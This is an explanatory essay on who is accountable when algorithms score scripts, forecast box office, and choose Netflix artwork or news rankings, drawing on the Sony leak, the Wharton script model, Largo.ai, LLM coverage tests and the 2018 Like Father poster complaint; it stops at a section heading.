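# Accountability for creative and editorial decisions made by algorithms

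## Who decides what a film or show says

Film studios, streaming services and publishers use models to help judge which scripts, scenes, stories and images are worth making, keeping or showing. These models are computer programs that find patterns in past examples, such as old screenplays and their box-office takings, and use them to produce an estimate or a choice for a new case. When a film misleads its audience, damages a reputation or leaves out a group of people, those affected may want to know who made that choice, which can be hard to find out if a model was involved.

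An editorial decision is a choice about what a work contains, whether it is made or published, or how a company presents it to an audience. The phrase comes from newspapers, but films and series involve just as many of these decisions, and different people have traditionally made them.

### From submission to withdrawal

Studios first choose which screenplays to develop. They receive far more than their executives can read, so they pay script readers to write script coverage, a summary and assessment that executives often read in place of the screenplay. A development executive takes up the few scripts that pass this stage. The formal approval to produce one of them is called the greenlight. Kelsey Farish, a technology and intellectual property lawyer, notes in JURIST's *AI and the Auteur* that a committee of top executives often makes this decision, weighing merchandising, spin-offs and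 theme parks along with the cost of the film. In television, particularly in Britain, a commissioning editor orders programmes for a channel or service.

Script notes come next. These are requests for changes, usually from the producer and the development executive. Some of this work now happens before a script exists. Brian Grazer, the co-founder of Imagine Entertainment, roughs out a story with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, before handing it to a writer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *As Hollywood leans into AI, the real battle is over likeness* (2026), he said that this stage could once take up to a year and now takes him about a week.

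The director normally prepares a first cut, while the studio or service usually keeps the right to the final one. Marketing staff choose the trailer, the poster and the one-line description. A broadcaster's scheduler decided where a title appeared by picking a time slot, and a streaming service does so by ranking titles in a catalogue. Distributors adapt the work for other markets through dubbing, subtitles and cuts.

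The last decision is whether to withdraw, and either the studio or the filmmaker can make it. In 2026 Amazon MGM Studios greenlit three animated series that came out of a trial of its own AI production tools. The filmmaker Jorge Gutierrez then pulled out of one of them, *Punky Duck*, after an online backlash over his use of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* (2026). Gutierrez drew the criticism even though Amazon had built the tools, paid for the trial and picked the series.

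### Shared decisions before AI

Outsiders rarely see how a greenlight committee decides which films to make, but in 2014 hackers leaked Sony Pictures' internal files. Stephen Follows' *How accurate are the numbers studios use to greenlight films?* examines 35 greenlight models from that leak and the emails around them. The models were financial forecasts and involved no AI. Each estimated a film's profit and loss over ten years, starting from a box-office figure that staff derived from comparable earlier films. Andrew Gumpert, who ran business affairs at Sony's Columbia Pictures, explained that the studio wanted $610m of profit on about $1,058m of production spending that year, so a film had to show a return of at least 58%.

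The emails show that many people influenced whether films met that hurdle, although on paper it left no one any discretion. Amy Pascal, who chaired the film studio, wrote that she could not approve one sequel without a profit on paper, and proposed to "see what numbers we need to put in to make it work". Gumpert found the comedy *Get Hard* about $800,000 short of its $24m target and expected a few tweaks to revenue and cost to close the gap. He also complained that the foreign estimates for *Pixels* had risen, almost doubling in France and Japan, and that his side learned of it only when a colleague read out a list in the meeting. For another project, Michael De Luca, then Columbia's president of production, entered one profit share himself because the colleague he had asked did not know it, and he wrote that someone else "made something up" for another share.

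It is hard to say from this evidence who decided to make *Pixels*. Business affairs watched the hurdle, someone else revised the foreign figures, and the heads of the studio approved the film. Any of them could have pointed to the forecast afterwards, though Follows shows that the people who used these forecasts knew how unreliable they were. Of the 35 films, 24 took less than their greenlight figure and only seven came within 20% of it. The forecasts still influenced decisions. Pascal refused to make the film that became *Bohemian Rhapsody* at a budget of $46.9m after the forecast put it $24m below the threshold.

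Tobias Queisser makes a related complaint about studios today. He runs Cinelytic, which sells forecasting software to studios, so he has an interest in the matter, as he acknowledges. In TheWrap's *Hollywood Is Restructuring Everything Except How It Decides* (2026), he writes that the forecast behind a greenlight often sits in one analyst's spreadsheet and leaves the company when the analyst does. He argues that no one is responsible for how a studio makes decisions because everyone shares the job, and he wants each studio to give it to a single senior executive.

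### Advising, filtering and acting

A model can enter this chain in three roles, which differ in how much a person sees before the decision takes effect.

A model's role is advisory when a person looks at both the material and the model's output before choosing. Warner Bros. signed up for Cinelytic's software in January 2020. Marketplace's *How Hollywood is using AI predictions in business decisions* (2020) gave setting festival bids for films and marketing budgets as examples of the software's use. A festival buyer can watch the film, look at the forecast and disagree with it.

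Filtering happens earlier, when the model's output determines which items reach a person at all. In Filmmaker Magazine's *Rise of the Machines*, Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and critic of such systems, gives the example of hiring software that sorts applications before anyone considers the applicants. A studio would be doing the same if it ran a thousand submitted scripts through a scoring program and sent the top fifty to its executives. The executives would choose freely among those fifty, but nobody would have looked at the other 950 and turned them down. The nearest thing to a responsible person would be whoever set the cut-off. Human script readers filter too, but they have read the scripts, and an executive can ask them what was wrong with one.

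A model acts on its own when its output reaches the audience without a person having chosen that particular result. Amazon's Prime Video uses AI to personalise recommendations and write shorter synopses, according to Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement*. Staff decide to offer recommendations and set the ranking program's aims, but no member of staff decides that a particular subscriber will see a particular thriller at the top of the screen. The synopses are less certain, because if an employee reads and approves each one before it appears, the employee has made the choice and the model's output was only a suggestion.

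The same software can play different roles depending on how a company uses it. A studio that prints a revenue forecast in a greenlight memo is using the model for advice. If the studio discards every submission below a certain forecast, it is using the model as a filter. A streaming service that orders its home page by the forecast is letting the model act directly. This is one reason a vendor's description of its product is little help in determining who is responsible for the result.

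### Accountability, answerability and liability

Accountability means that an identified person or body must explain a decision and face consequences for it. Answerability is the part of accountability that requires giving others reasons. Liability is narrower and means being legally required to pay compensation, make a correction or accept punishment for content. An episode of *Maniac*, a 2018 Netflix series, shows how the three differ.

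The director, Cary Fukunaga, told GQ that he and his colleagues had enjoyed writing an episode that peeled back layers of story and then reversed them all. Netflix's viewing data suggested that the show would lose viewers at that point, halfway through the season, so they changed the episode. In Quartz's report on the interview, *The algorithm’s argument is gonna win*, Fukunaga describes the decision as "100 percent based on audience participation".

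Fukunaga gave a reason for restructuring the episode that anyone can understand and dispute, so in the ordinary sense he answered for the change. But this falls short of accountability, because he volunteered the explanation in a magazine profile, under no evident duty to give it, and the Netflix staff who brought him the data go unnamed. Nor does any liability arise, because restructuring an episode to keep viewers watching does no legal wrong to anybody. If the rewritten episode had falsely shown a real and recognisable person committing a crime, however, Netflix might have owed damages for defamation even if no employee could explain how the scene got there. Whether someone can explain content is therefore a separate question from whether anyone is legally liable for it.

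Fukunaga also said in the interview that "the algorithm's argument is gonna win at the end of the day". But in the rest of his account, people at Netflix look at a draft and tell its author how many viewers a given choice will lose. The longer quotation in LAist ends with the question of whether the people making the show want to make a creative decision at the risk of losing part of the audience. *The Algorithm is a Lie* (2022), by the pseudonymous industry analyst Entertainment Strategy Guy, cites Fukunaga's remark as perhaps the purest statement of belief in an "almighty algorithm", which the analyst regards as a myth. This scepticism about the technology is probably healthy, but it makes the problem of responsibility worse, because if the analyst is right, "the algorithm" is a name for something that executives did.

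### The worry and the reply

In July 2023, after a screening of his film *Oppenheimer*, Christopher Nolan complained that people in his business talk about algorithms without knowing what they are. Euronews' *We have to hold people accountable for what they do* (2023) quotes him as adding that "they just don't want to take responsibility for whatever that algorithm does." The FPS Review's *Christopher Nolan Thinks People Are Going to Blame AI for Everything* quotes his remark to Wired the same year that companies use algorithms, and now AI, "as a means of evading responsibility for their actions". He made a similar argument in 2026 as president of the Directors Guild of America, the directors' union. TheWrap's *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections* reports his view that companies portray AI as a Frankenstein's monster to escape accountability for what it does.

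Nolan names no executive or film in these remarks, and most of them concern companies in general, including on weapons. They are evidence of what an experienced director believes about his industry, but they do not document a studio using the black-box defence with an aggrieved viewer. That defence holds that no person is accountable for a piece of content because a model made the choice and nobody can say why.

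Farish, in the JURIST commentary of January 2020, observed that audiences happily accept computer-generated effects but struggle with the idea of technology becoming an "autonomous authority in the creative process". Steven Spielberg also objects to giving AI that authority. He says in Film News' *Sir Christopher Nolan thinks young people reject 'AI slop'* that AI may help him find locations, but it should not have "the final word on anything creative" or tell him that he has the wrong antagonist. The critic Charles Bramesco, in *Hollywood’s major studios are bowing before the almighty algorithm*, expects studios to make more of the same because the programs learn from what has already worked. A better model could resolve Bramesco's complaint, but not Nolan's.

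Several industry figures and observers say that people still make the creative decisions. When Warner Bros. signed its deal, Tatiana Siegel of the Hollywood Reporter told Marketplace that the software could not make creative decisions and that people with "guts" would have to. Farish conceded at the time that it was difficult to imagine a casting decision without a human executive's final approval. In March 2026, Albert Cheng, who heads AI Studios at Amazon MGM, defended to Axios a "creator in the loop" model in which people make the decisions throughout. *Human in the Loop* (Finney, 2025), a guide to AI for the film business, likewise describes AI as a set of tools and says that how they are used is entirely up to the people using them.

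In TheWrap, Queisser also distinguishes forecasting software, which "helps people decide", from programs that generate scripts, images or performances. Much of Hollywood's quarrel over AI is about the generative programs. Rushfield (2026) reports in *First Look* that a group of filmmakers and technologists has tried to settle it with a framework that sets apart work in which generative tools stay under close human control.

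Some of those who say that people still make the decisions have an interest in saying so. Cheng told Axios that Amazon needs human input at every stage to protect its copyrights. The Cinelytic Group (2026) assures customers that its product "doesn't make decisions for you", and a supplier that doesn't decide is harder to blame. Farish expected such suppliers to write contracts that exclude as much liability as possible for wrong predictions. These interests don't make the claim false. If a vendor's contract and advertising both assign the decision to the studio, the studio will find it harder to shift responsibility to the vendor.

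The best argument on this side is that data makes it easier to hold people accountable for their decisions. In *Hollywood’s Real Disruption Problem Isn’t Netflix. It’s a Fear of Data*, Queisser recalls a studio's chief technology officer telling him in 2018 that nobody there wanted more transparency because it would bring more accountability, and people feared for their jobs. An executive who overrules a recorded forecast can't escape blame if the film fails. But the same record partly protects an executive who follows the forecast, and the Sony emails show how readily people produced the forecast they needed.

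The recent flop of *Digger*, with Tom Cruise, gives the reply some support. The film took $8m on its opening weekend in the United States and Canada in 2026, and the trade outlet Deadline estimated the loss at around $150m. According to Follows, Deadline had also heard that De Luca, by then running film at Warner Bros. with Pamela Abdy, had put the project through a system of comparable films that justified a $125m budget. The report named both executives, so the system did not shield them. But a greenlight of that size is about the most visible decision a studio makes, and people are seldom named when a filter removes a script or a note arrives with viewing data attached.

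## How models score scripts and forecast success

For the Sony forecasts, staff began by picking earlier films that resembled the new one. Forecasting software makes the comparison statistically, across hundreds or thousands of films. It produces an importance score, which represents how much a script matters, usually as a forecast of revenue or viewing.

Most of these products follow the same steps. A user supplies the script or a list of facts about the project. The program turns these into features, which are quantities it can compare across films, such as genre, length or the amount of gun violence. The developer has already trained the model on past films, adjusting it until its estimates came close to what those films earned. The model uses the new project's features to forecast its earnings, and the user receives the forecast in a report, often with a list of comparable films and casting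 suggestions.

### The Wharton model

The method goes back to Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang (2007), three researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. In *From Story Line to Box Office*, they tried to predict a film's return on investment from its story alone. They took the studio's income to be 55% of the American box office and compared that with the production budget. Their sample was 281 films from 2001 to 2004, but they could find only 52 of the scripts in electronic form, so they used "spoilers", detailed plot summaries that viewers post online after seeing a film.

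Software at the time could not follow a plot, so the researchers hired three people with film training to read the summaries. These judges assigned genres and answered 22 yes-or-no questions drawn from screenwriting manuals, such as whether the hero was sympathetic and whether the ending was surprising. The score for each question was the number of judges who said yes, from 0 to 3. Microsoft Word's grammar checker supplied further features, including the number of sentences and the share in the passive voice.

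The last set of features came from word counts. To choose which words to keep, the researchers gave each one an "importance index":

I = (1 − d/D) × N

Here N is the number of times the word occurs across all the summaries, d is the number of summaries that contain it, and D is the total number of summaries. Suppose there are 200 summaries. "The" appears in every one, so the bracket and the index are both zero. If "shoot" occurs 300 times in 50 summaries, it scores 225, while a word that occurs three times in a single summary scores about 3. The index therefore picks out words that are common in some films and absent from others. It does not measure whether a scene matters to the story. The researchers kept the top 100 words and condensed them into two factors, one for dialogue and one for violence.

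They then fitted regression trees. A tree divides the training films into two groups using whichever feature best separates high returns from low ones, and then divides each group again. The tree for all 200 training films first separated action films from the rest, then divided the action films by whether their characters behaved logically. A single tree can change completely if a few films change, so the researchers grew 1,000 trees on random resamples of the data and averaged their predictions.

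For the test, the model predicted whether each of the remaining 81 films would do better or worse than the median return of the training films, a loss of 27.2%. It was right for 61.7% of them, compared with 51.3% for guessing. It was much better at identifying weak films than strong ones, correctly classifying 34 of the 40 below the median but only 16 of the 41 above it. Even so, the 30 films with the highest forecasts would have returned 5.1% as a group, whereas 30 films chosen at random lost 18.6% on average.

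These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the people who wrote the summaries had already seen the films. Eliashberg and colleagues concede that viewers may write differently about good films, though they think the matter-of-fact style of spoilers reduces this problem. But the three features that appeared most often in their trees were passive sentences, violent words and the number of sentences, and passive sentences and sentence count describe the viewer's prose at least as much as the film. The later *Assessing Box Office Performance Using Movie Scripts* (Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang, 2014) used scripts and estimated budgets, but still needed human input.

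### Cinelytic and ScriptBook

Cinelytic's software forecasts a film's revenue from facts about the project. *No, A.I. isn't deciding which movies to green-light* (Reilly, 2020) describes a demonstration by Queisser, the company's chief executive. The user enters the cast, genre, rating, themes and release plan, including the number of cinemas, and the program compares the project with films from the last three to five years. It also draws on a database of 550,000 actors, writers, directors and producers, and scores actors on their economic value. A producer can swap one lead for another and see how the forecast changes in Europe or Asia. The program produces a range of revenue forecasts, each with a confidence level, and Queisser calls the middle one the "base case".

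When news of the Warner Bros. deal broke, one headline said that Hollywood was replacing artists with AI. Reilly thought people had overreacted. The client was Warner's international division, and Queisser said he did not believe an algorithm could "run a script and understand whether the story is good". Cinelytic has since released Callaia, which does produce script coverage. According to LAist, its reports run to more than 35 pages and include comparable films, casting and release strategies. LAist found the casting and release advice limited.

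Queisser offered Reilly several forecasts as evidence of Cinelytic's accuracy. Cinelytic had predicted that *Hellboy* would take $23.2m at the American box office, and it took $21.9m. It had predicted $126.1m for *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood*, which took $142.5m. These forecasts and those for *Rocketman* and *What Men Want* were all within 12% of the result, far better than Sony's record. But Cinelytic chose the examples, and Reilly doesn't say when it made the forecasts or how many others it got wrong.

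The timing of a forecast matters a great deal. Before *Joker* was finished, Cinelytic's base case was $130m from 3,600 cinemas. After enthusiastic reviews at the Toronto festival, Cinelytic reran the forecast with 4,300 cinemas and got $270m. A greenlight committee has to decide long before any festival, so it can't use such reviews.

ScriptBook, a Belgian company, analyses the screenplay itself. Zalipour (2026) reports in *AI at the greenlight* that the company trained its system on more than 6,500 screenplays with known box-office results, and that the system outputs a probability of success. Those details come from ScriptBook's website and don't show that the product works. Farish doubted in JURIST that such services could anticipate outliers. *Blade Runner* starred Harrison Ford but took only $33m against a budget of $28m, while *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Fight Club* did poorly in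 cinemas and found admirers later. A box-office target measures only a film's first run, so a model that rejected *Shawshank* would have been right by that measure.

### Largo.ai and *Come Together*

Zalipour, who teaches screen production at Auckland University of Technology, saw such a system assess a film she wrote with a German writer-director. *Come Together* is a German–New Zealand drama about a Syrian surgeon, a Muslim refugee with post-traumatic stress disorder, who comes to Christchurch to forget her past and forms an unlikely friendship. The German producer uploaded a draft of the script to Largo.ai, a Swiss service, and received a set of reports made up mostly of charts and tables with little explanation.

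The reports forecast a domestic opening of about $3.6m, a domestic total of $12.9m and $2.4m from streaming. They put the production budget at $2.75m, with another $3.3m for prints and advertising. Zalipour took these figures as confirmation that the film would never be a blockbuster. They also implied a modest profit, because under the Wharton paper's 55% rule the producers would get back about $7.1m from cinemas on costs of just over $6m. The study doesn't give the film's actual takings, so it can't show whether the forecast was accurate.

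Other parts of the reports matched what the team already believed. They named adults over 30 as the main audience and listed *Ida* and *Incendies* among the comparable films. The genre analysis, however, gave the script 6.47% for science fiction and 14.13% for horror, although the script contains neither. Zalipour suspects that the program misclassified the tension of a refugee's story as horror and its poetic imagery as speculative fiction.

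These percentages are hard to interpret. The nine genre figures add up to about 170%, so they can't be shares of a single film. If each is a separate measure of resemblance, 6.47% may only mean that the script is hardly science fiction. That reading explains the horror score less well, since horror scored slightly higher than romance.

The casting suggestions came with match scores, such as 96% for one actress in the lead role. For three male characters, all New Zealanders with white supremacist views, the reports listed actors of Pacific Island and American backgrounds, apparently because they had muscular builds and shaved heads. For a nurse of European descent, the reports listed actors from outside New Zealand who were the right age and had played nurses.

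The team didn't change the script. According to the reports, the first act was longer than usual, but the writers had intended that. Zalipour found the charts of each character's appearances interesting. One producer had called it "a bit depressing" that their work could be reduced to a recipe.

Zalipour argues that reports like these push filmmakers towards whatever has succeeded before. As a co-writer, she is not a neutral judge of how well a program analysed her script. This is also a single case, and the pressure was easy to resist. Readers were free to ignore the reports, which didn't include estimates of how much more the film would earn if the team followed a suggestion. A writer whose financier had ordered the report would find it harder to ignore.

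### Coverage written by language models

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write coverage. Most of the dedicated coverage products come from teams of three or four people who have built a screenplay interface on top of a general model, according to Variety's *AI Vs. Script Readers* (2025). Variety found no formal use at the studios in October 2025, though independent producers and agencies were using these tools. Agents and assistants at the talent agency WME sort submissions with a program called ScriptSense, according to RightsTech's *Hollywood Script Readers Fear AI* (2025).

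AI coverage appeals to producers mainly because it saves time. A producer writing in The Ankler estimates that it saves his small company three hours a script, or about 1,500 hours a year. Vendors also claim that their tools are fairer than human readers. No Film School's *Finally Get Script Feedback In Just a Few Minutes*, a promotional piece for a service called Greenlight Coverage, promises that "with a computer, it's always an objective response". But a program can also favor certain kinds of script, and it will do so across every script it processes, whereas a writer who meets one hostile human reader can try another.

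Independent tests support the claims about summaries much better than the claims about judgment. The Editors Guild, the union for the studios' full-time script readers, oversaw a comparison of several programs with human readers. The programs wrote one-line descriptions as well as the readers did, or perhaps better, and their longer summaries were passable. They failed at notes and at judging whether a script was good or original. That result suits the guild, whose members stand to lose work, although the guild did concede that the programs were good at one-line descriptions. Outside the guild, *I Can't Believe LLMs Still Can't Write Drama*, a 2026 study of how well language models continue drama scripts, also used models as judges. On two of the five qualities it compared, the models' agreement with human judges was not statistically significant.

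The newest test concerns Quilty, a service that launched in March 2026. Quilty (2026) says that it divides the work among twelve AI models and scores each project from 0 to 100, creating a "common language for merit-based greenlight decisions". TheWrap gave it the scripts of four released films:

| Film | Quilty score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Christy* | 71 | Took $2.3m on a $15m budget |
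| *Barbie* | 70 | Took $1.44bn |
| *Sinners* | 69 | Took $369m and won an Oscar for its script |
| *Die Hard* | 63 | Took over $140m on a $28m budget in 1988 |

The overall score includes story, cultural resonance and ease of production, so it isn't purely a forecast of takings. But on commercial viability alone, *Christy* beat *Barbie* by 61 to 57. TheWrap admits that it had no strict method for choosing the films, and Quilty assessed each one as a release for 2027 or 2028, which puts *Die Hard* at a disadvantage. Four scripts are too few to establish an error rate, but they do show that a gap of a point or two means very little, and a studio that ranked projects by score would be relying on gaps like that.

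Famous scripts are also poor test material because a language model may have seen the finished film in its training data. The script consultant Calvisi, in *AI Script Coverage*, gave Google's Gemini an early draft of the *Breaking Bad* pilot in which the character later known as Jesse had a different name. Gemini's coverage still called him Jesse. Calvisi sells human coverage and has an interest in the result, but the error is easy to verify. Quilty says it removes identifying details to prevent this. A team at Columbia Engineering addressed the problem in an earlier study of summaries by assembling an original set of stories. A convincing test of script coverage would similarly need to use unproduced screenplays.

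### What an accurate filter discards

Even a model with a good record can mislead its users, because most scripts would not succeed. Suppose a producer has 200 scripts, 20 of which would make successful films, and a model that correctly identifies 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures. The model would pick 52 scripts, and 36 of them would fail. The Wharton model correctly identified 85% of weak films but only 39% of strong ones.

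| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| Model rejects | 4 | 144 | 148 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The model recommends 52 scripts, of which 16 would succeed and 36 would fail. A recommended script therefore has about a 31% chance of success, though an executive who hears "80% accurate" may well assume the chance is 80%. That is still about three times the success rate of scripts picked at random. Accuracy is a poor guide, since a program that rejected all 200 scripts would be right 90% of the time.

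If the producer reads only the recommended scripts, four successes go unread. With the hit rates from the Wharton test, the model would recommend about 35 scripts, including eight successes, and the other 12 successes would go unread. The comparison is rough because beating the median return is easier than being one of the best 20 in 200.

The producer will find out about the 36 bad recommendations by reading the scripts or, at greater cost, by making them. But nobody makes the four missed scripts, so they have no takings to compare with the forecast and never enter the data used to train the next model. A filter will therefore tend to look better than it is.

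*From Script to $100K Equity Financing*, a sponsored item on No Film School, describes a competition in which an algorithm assesses scripts before industry professionals do. The winner gets $100,000 in financing and guaranteed distribution.

### How a forecast changes the film

A revenue model only estimates how much money a film will make, but the person who acts on the estimate changes the content. The simplest way is by selection, because a studio that makes the higher-scoring of two scripts also decides which story the public will see.

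A studio can also alter a project to raise its score. For example, a model might forecast $20m for a drama about a hospital that covers up a patient's death if the film is rated R, which keeps out unaccompanied under-17s, and $26m if it has the milder PG-13 rating. An executive asks for the PG-13 version, and the writer cuts the scene in which the patient dies. The film is now gentler on the hospital, though the executive did not consider whether it should be and the forecast did not take that question into account.

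The forecast may not justify the change. A model trained on past films can find that PG-13 dramas earned more, but those films may have earned more because they had bigger stars or wider releases. Cutting a scene to get a PG-13 rating would not give this film either one. Eliashberg and colleagues warned that they could not measure the separate effect of any one feature, because the features interact. This is easy to forget when software lets a producer change one input and see a new revenue forecast.

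People disagree about whether such models narrow what studios make. Eliashberg and colleagues expected their method to suggest broad regularities that left room for creativity. Farish pointed out that women and girls had only 33% of the speaking or named parts in the top 100 films of 2017 and 2018, so a model might treat a male lead as the safer choice. Queisser told Reilly the opposite was true, because films with diverse casts had done very well recently and Cinelytic ignored older results. Either could be right about a particular model, depending on the films in its data, but in both cases past box office results would influence who appears on screen.

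Scoring services can influence scripts for reasons unrelated to audiences. VersusMedia (2026) sells simulated audience reviews through FilmPilot.ai and recommends scripts rated PG-13 or lower "for optimal results". A filmmaker who wants a useful report therefore has a reason to submit a milder script.

The casting lists for *Come Together* could have changed the film more than any note on its structure. The film deals with white supremacy in Christchurch, and casting a Pacific Islander as a white supremacist would have given those scenes a different meaning. The program had matched faces and builds, but the writers saw the problem at once because they knew each character's purpose in the story.

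Coverage from a language model can also comment directly on the content. Quilty's report on *Sinners* said the script's "casual slurs" and dialogue would need heavy rewriting to avoid a backlash in 2028. Another new feature, described in The Ankler, lets a studio check within minutes whether a writer has followed its notes. If a program also wrote the notes, the studio could demand a change to a scene and confirm the writer had made it before anyone there had read the script.

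## How models present, summarise and alter finished works

Once a film is finished, software can select its poster, summarise its plot or replace an actor's face, and audiences may see the result before anyone at the company does. A studio's note on a script, by contrast, changes nothing until a writer acts on it.

### How Netflix chooses an image

Netflix keeps a set of images for each title and shows different ones to different members. *Artwork Personalization at Netflix*, by Chandrashekar, Amat and colleagues, explained the original system in December 2017. Someone who watches a lot of romances might see Matt Damon with Minnie Driver on the tile for *Good Will Hunting*, while a comedy fan might see Robin Williams.

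The system is a contextual bandit, a program that learns by trial and error which option works best in which circumstances. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. *Artwork Personalization at Netflix* (Basilico, 2018), a talk by one of the same engineers, explains the idea with a gambler who faces several machines with unknown odds and can play only one at a time. Each pull may pay out, and it also gives the gambler information about that machine's odds.

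Netflix uses a bandit algorithm, which learns from the results of its earlier choices, to pick the image each member sees for a title. Artists and designers produce up to a few dozen images per title. When a member plays the title, the algorithm can record a success, which engineers call a reward, but some plays don't count. A member who starts a film and soon gives up may have been misled by the image, so Netflix looks at the quality of the viewing before it treats the image as a success.

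Basilico uses an example with three images. The simplest rule is to show the image with the best record most of the time, but to pick one at random with a small probability, ε. If ε is 10%, the chances for the next viewer are:

| Image | Plays so far | Chance of appearing next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 out of 4 | 93.3% |
| B | 0 out of 2 | 3.3% |
| C | 1 out of 3 | 3.3% |

Image A's chance is 1 − 2ε/3, because a random pick can also land on A. Engineers call the random picks "exploration". Without them, B might never appear again, even though two refusals are weak evidence that nobody likes it.

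Another rule, Thompson sampling, explores more when there is little evidence. For each image, the program randomly draws a plausible success rate from a range that narrows as the image is shown more often. It then shows the image with the highest draw. In Basilico's example, the program draws 59% for image C and 38% for image A, so the viewer sees C despite its weaker record.

The odds described so far are the same for every member. In a contextual bandit, they also depend on the member's context, which can include the titles and genres they have watched, their country and language, their device and the time of day. A model predicts how likely the member is to play the film after seeing each image, and Netflix shows the image with the highest prediction, except when it is exploring.

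Netflix also records the probability that each image would be shown. Engineers need this probability to test a new model on old data, because images that the previous model favoured will have received most of the plays. They correct for this by dividing each play by the probability that its image would be shown. A play therefore counts as 20 if its image had a 5% chance of being shown, and as about 1.1 if the chance was 90%.

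*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes the current system for choosing which image each Netflix member sees for a title. The older models identified each image only by a number, so they had no information about a new image until members had reacted to it. The new model also receives an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the image looks like. If a member has often responded to images that feature a certain performer, the model can favour that performer's image for a new title from the first day. Once a day, Netflix selects images for the roughly 500 titles each member is most likely to come across. For other titles, it shows the image that performs best across all members.

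When Netflix redesigned its television home screen, members with the new model watched 0.184% more than a control group with the old one. Kong and colleagues calculate that this small gain would amount to about 350 million extra hours a year across the service, which helps explain why Netflix puts so much engineering into thumbnails.

People still make several decisions. According to Basilico's slides, "Creatives select the images that are available". Engineers decide what counts as a reward and how much exploration to allow. But no employee decides that a particular member will see Robin Williams, because there were over 130 million members at the time of the talk, too many for employees to choose an image for each one.

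### The complaint about race

In October 2018 the writer and podcast host Stacia L. Brown noticed that Netflix was advertising the comedy *Like Father* to her with an image of two Black actors, Leonard Ouzts and Blaire Brooks, although the film's stars, Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer, are white. Brown estimated that Ouzts and Brooks had perhaps ten minutes on screen and 20 lines between them. According to TheWrap's *Netflix Denies Serving Up Posters Based on Users' Race* (2018), she also found Chiwetel Ejiofor in the image for *Love Actually* and RJ Cyler in the one for *Sierra Burgess Is a Loser*. She asked whether other Black subscribers were seeing the same thing. The Drum's *Netflix accused of targeting black viewers with reconfigured posters and marketing* (2018) reported that Black subscribers had accused the company of targeting them by ethnicity.

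A Netflix spokesperson replied that the company doesn't ask members for their race, gender or ethnicity and so can't use that information. "The only information we use is a member's viewing history," the statement added. The engineers' post ten months earlier had listed other signals the system could use, such as country, language and device, though not race.

This answers the accusation that Netflix looks up a member's race and picks a poster to match, and there is no evidence that it did. But Brown was describing what appeared on her screen, and a model can produce that result from viewing history, without any record of race. Suppose that 60% of Black members and 15% of other members have recently watched several films with Black leads. If the model shows the Ouzts and Brooks image to everyone with that history and no one else, Black members will be four times as likely as other members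 to get it.

Film marketers had already deliberately used a substitute for data on race. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why did Universal 'white-wash' trailers for 'Straight Outta Compton'?* describes how Universal made separate trailers for different racial groups. Facebook didn't ask its users for their race either, so Universal's marketers used its "affinity groups" to decide who saw which trailer. They did this knowingly and a studio employee explained it, but at Netflix the same kind of sorting could happen without anyone intending it.

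Axios' *The pitfalls of online personalization* (2018) noted that it was hard to say if the algorithms had picked up viewers' preferences for minority actors. Brown had only a handful of images from one account, and some of them may have been random tests. There were also counterexamples. A writer at ScreenCrush saw an image for *Mudbound* that showed only Garrett Hedlund, a white actor whose name came after those of three Black actors on the official poster.

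The best evidence came later, when Gershon (2026), in *Under the Cover of Blackness*, set up Netflix profiles with different viewing histories and compared the images they received. The profiles got distinct patterns of racial representation, including differences in colour, composition and facial expression. Some reproduced stereotypes and others subverted them. The study was an exploratory pilot, so it can't show how common the effect is, but it suggests that viewing history alone can produce the kind of difference Brown described. Meyerend (2023), in *The algorithm knows I'm Black*, goes further, arguing that Netflix constructs Black users as Black subjects to keep them engaged. That may be a fair description of the effect, but it's harder to show that anyone at Netflix intended it.

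Brown also had a simpler objection, that a picture of two minor characters misrepresents who the film is about, regardless of who else saw it. Basilico's own first requirement for a good image is that it be representative. Netflix's reward offers some protection, because a viewer who feels cheated and switches off won't count as a success, though one who watches to the end despite feeling cheated probably will.

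Netflix was in a good position to investigate. In his talk, less than three weeks after Brown's tweet, Basilico listed what the system stored for each selection: the chosen image, its exploration probability, the other candidates and the facts about the member that the model had used. From those records, staff could have checked whether Brown's image was a random pick or the model's top choice. They could also have used invented profiles, as Gershon later did, to test for a racial pattern without asking anyone's race. In its public statement, Netflix instead described the model's inputs and said little about its outputs. Whoever approved the picture of Ouzts and Brooks as one of the images for *Like Father* could also have explained why it represented the film fairly to any viewer.

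### Ranking the news

News sites used bandit algorithms before Netflix applied them to posters. To test its models, Netflix used a technique called replay, which Chandrashekar and colleagues credit to a 2011 paper by Lihong Li and three co-authors on recommending news articles. Replay starts with a log of randomly chosen stories shown to readers. The researcher keeps only the cases where the random choice matched what a new model would have chosen, then counts how often readers clicked.

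Li and his co-authors worked with data from Yahoo's front page. Human editors there chose a pool of current stories they judged worth running, and a program learned from readers' clicks which one to show first.

A newsroom can also automate its front page and still let its editors judge how important each story is. Suppose a site has one story about a council that failed to inspect a care home and another about an actor's divorce. The editors rate the first 5 out of 5 and the second 2. The software combines each rating with the story's age and puts the care home story at the top. If the site ranked by clicks instead, and 2% of the readers who saw the care home story opened it compared with 6% for the divorce, the divorce would lead.

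Software arranges both pages, but a reader who dislikes the first can ask the editor why the care home story got a 5. On the second site, nobody compared the two stories. The person who decided that clicks should set the order can defend the rule by saying that it gives readers what they want. That is a reason to rank all stories by clicks, but it doesn't address whether the care home story mattered more than the divorce story.

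The rule also relies on a poor measure of importance. If a headline tells readers that the council has closed the care home, many will have learned what they needed and won't click, and the program will record that as a lack of interest.

Editors' ratings can go wrong too. A story that deserved a 5 in the morning may stay at the top all day because nobody lowered the rating after bigger news arrived. This is an ordinary oversight by an identifiable person, and an editor can correct it in a few seconds. To change the order on the other site, someone would have to override the program or change what it rewards, and changing what it rewards would affect every other story as well. Any legal protection for the ranking would not change this difference.

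### The *Fallout* recap

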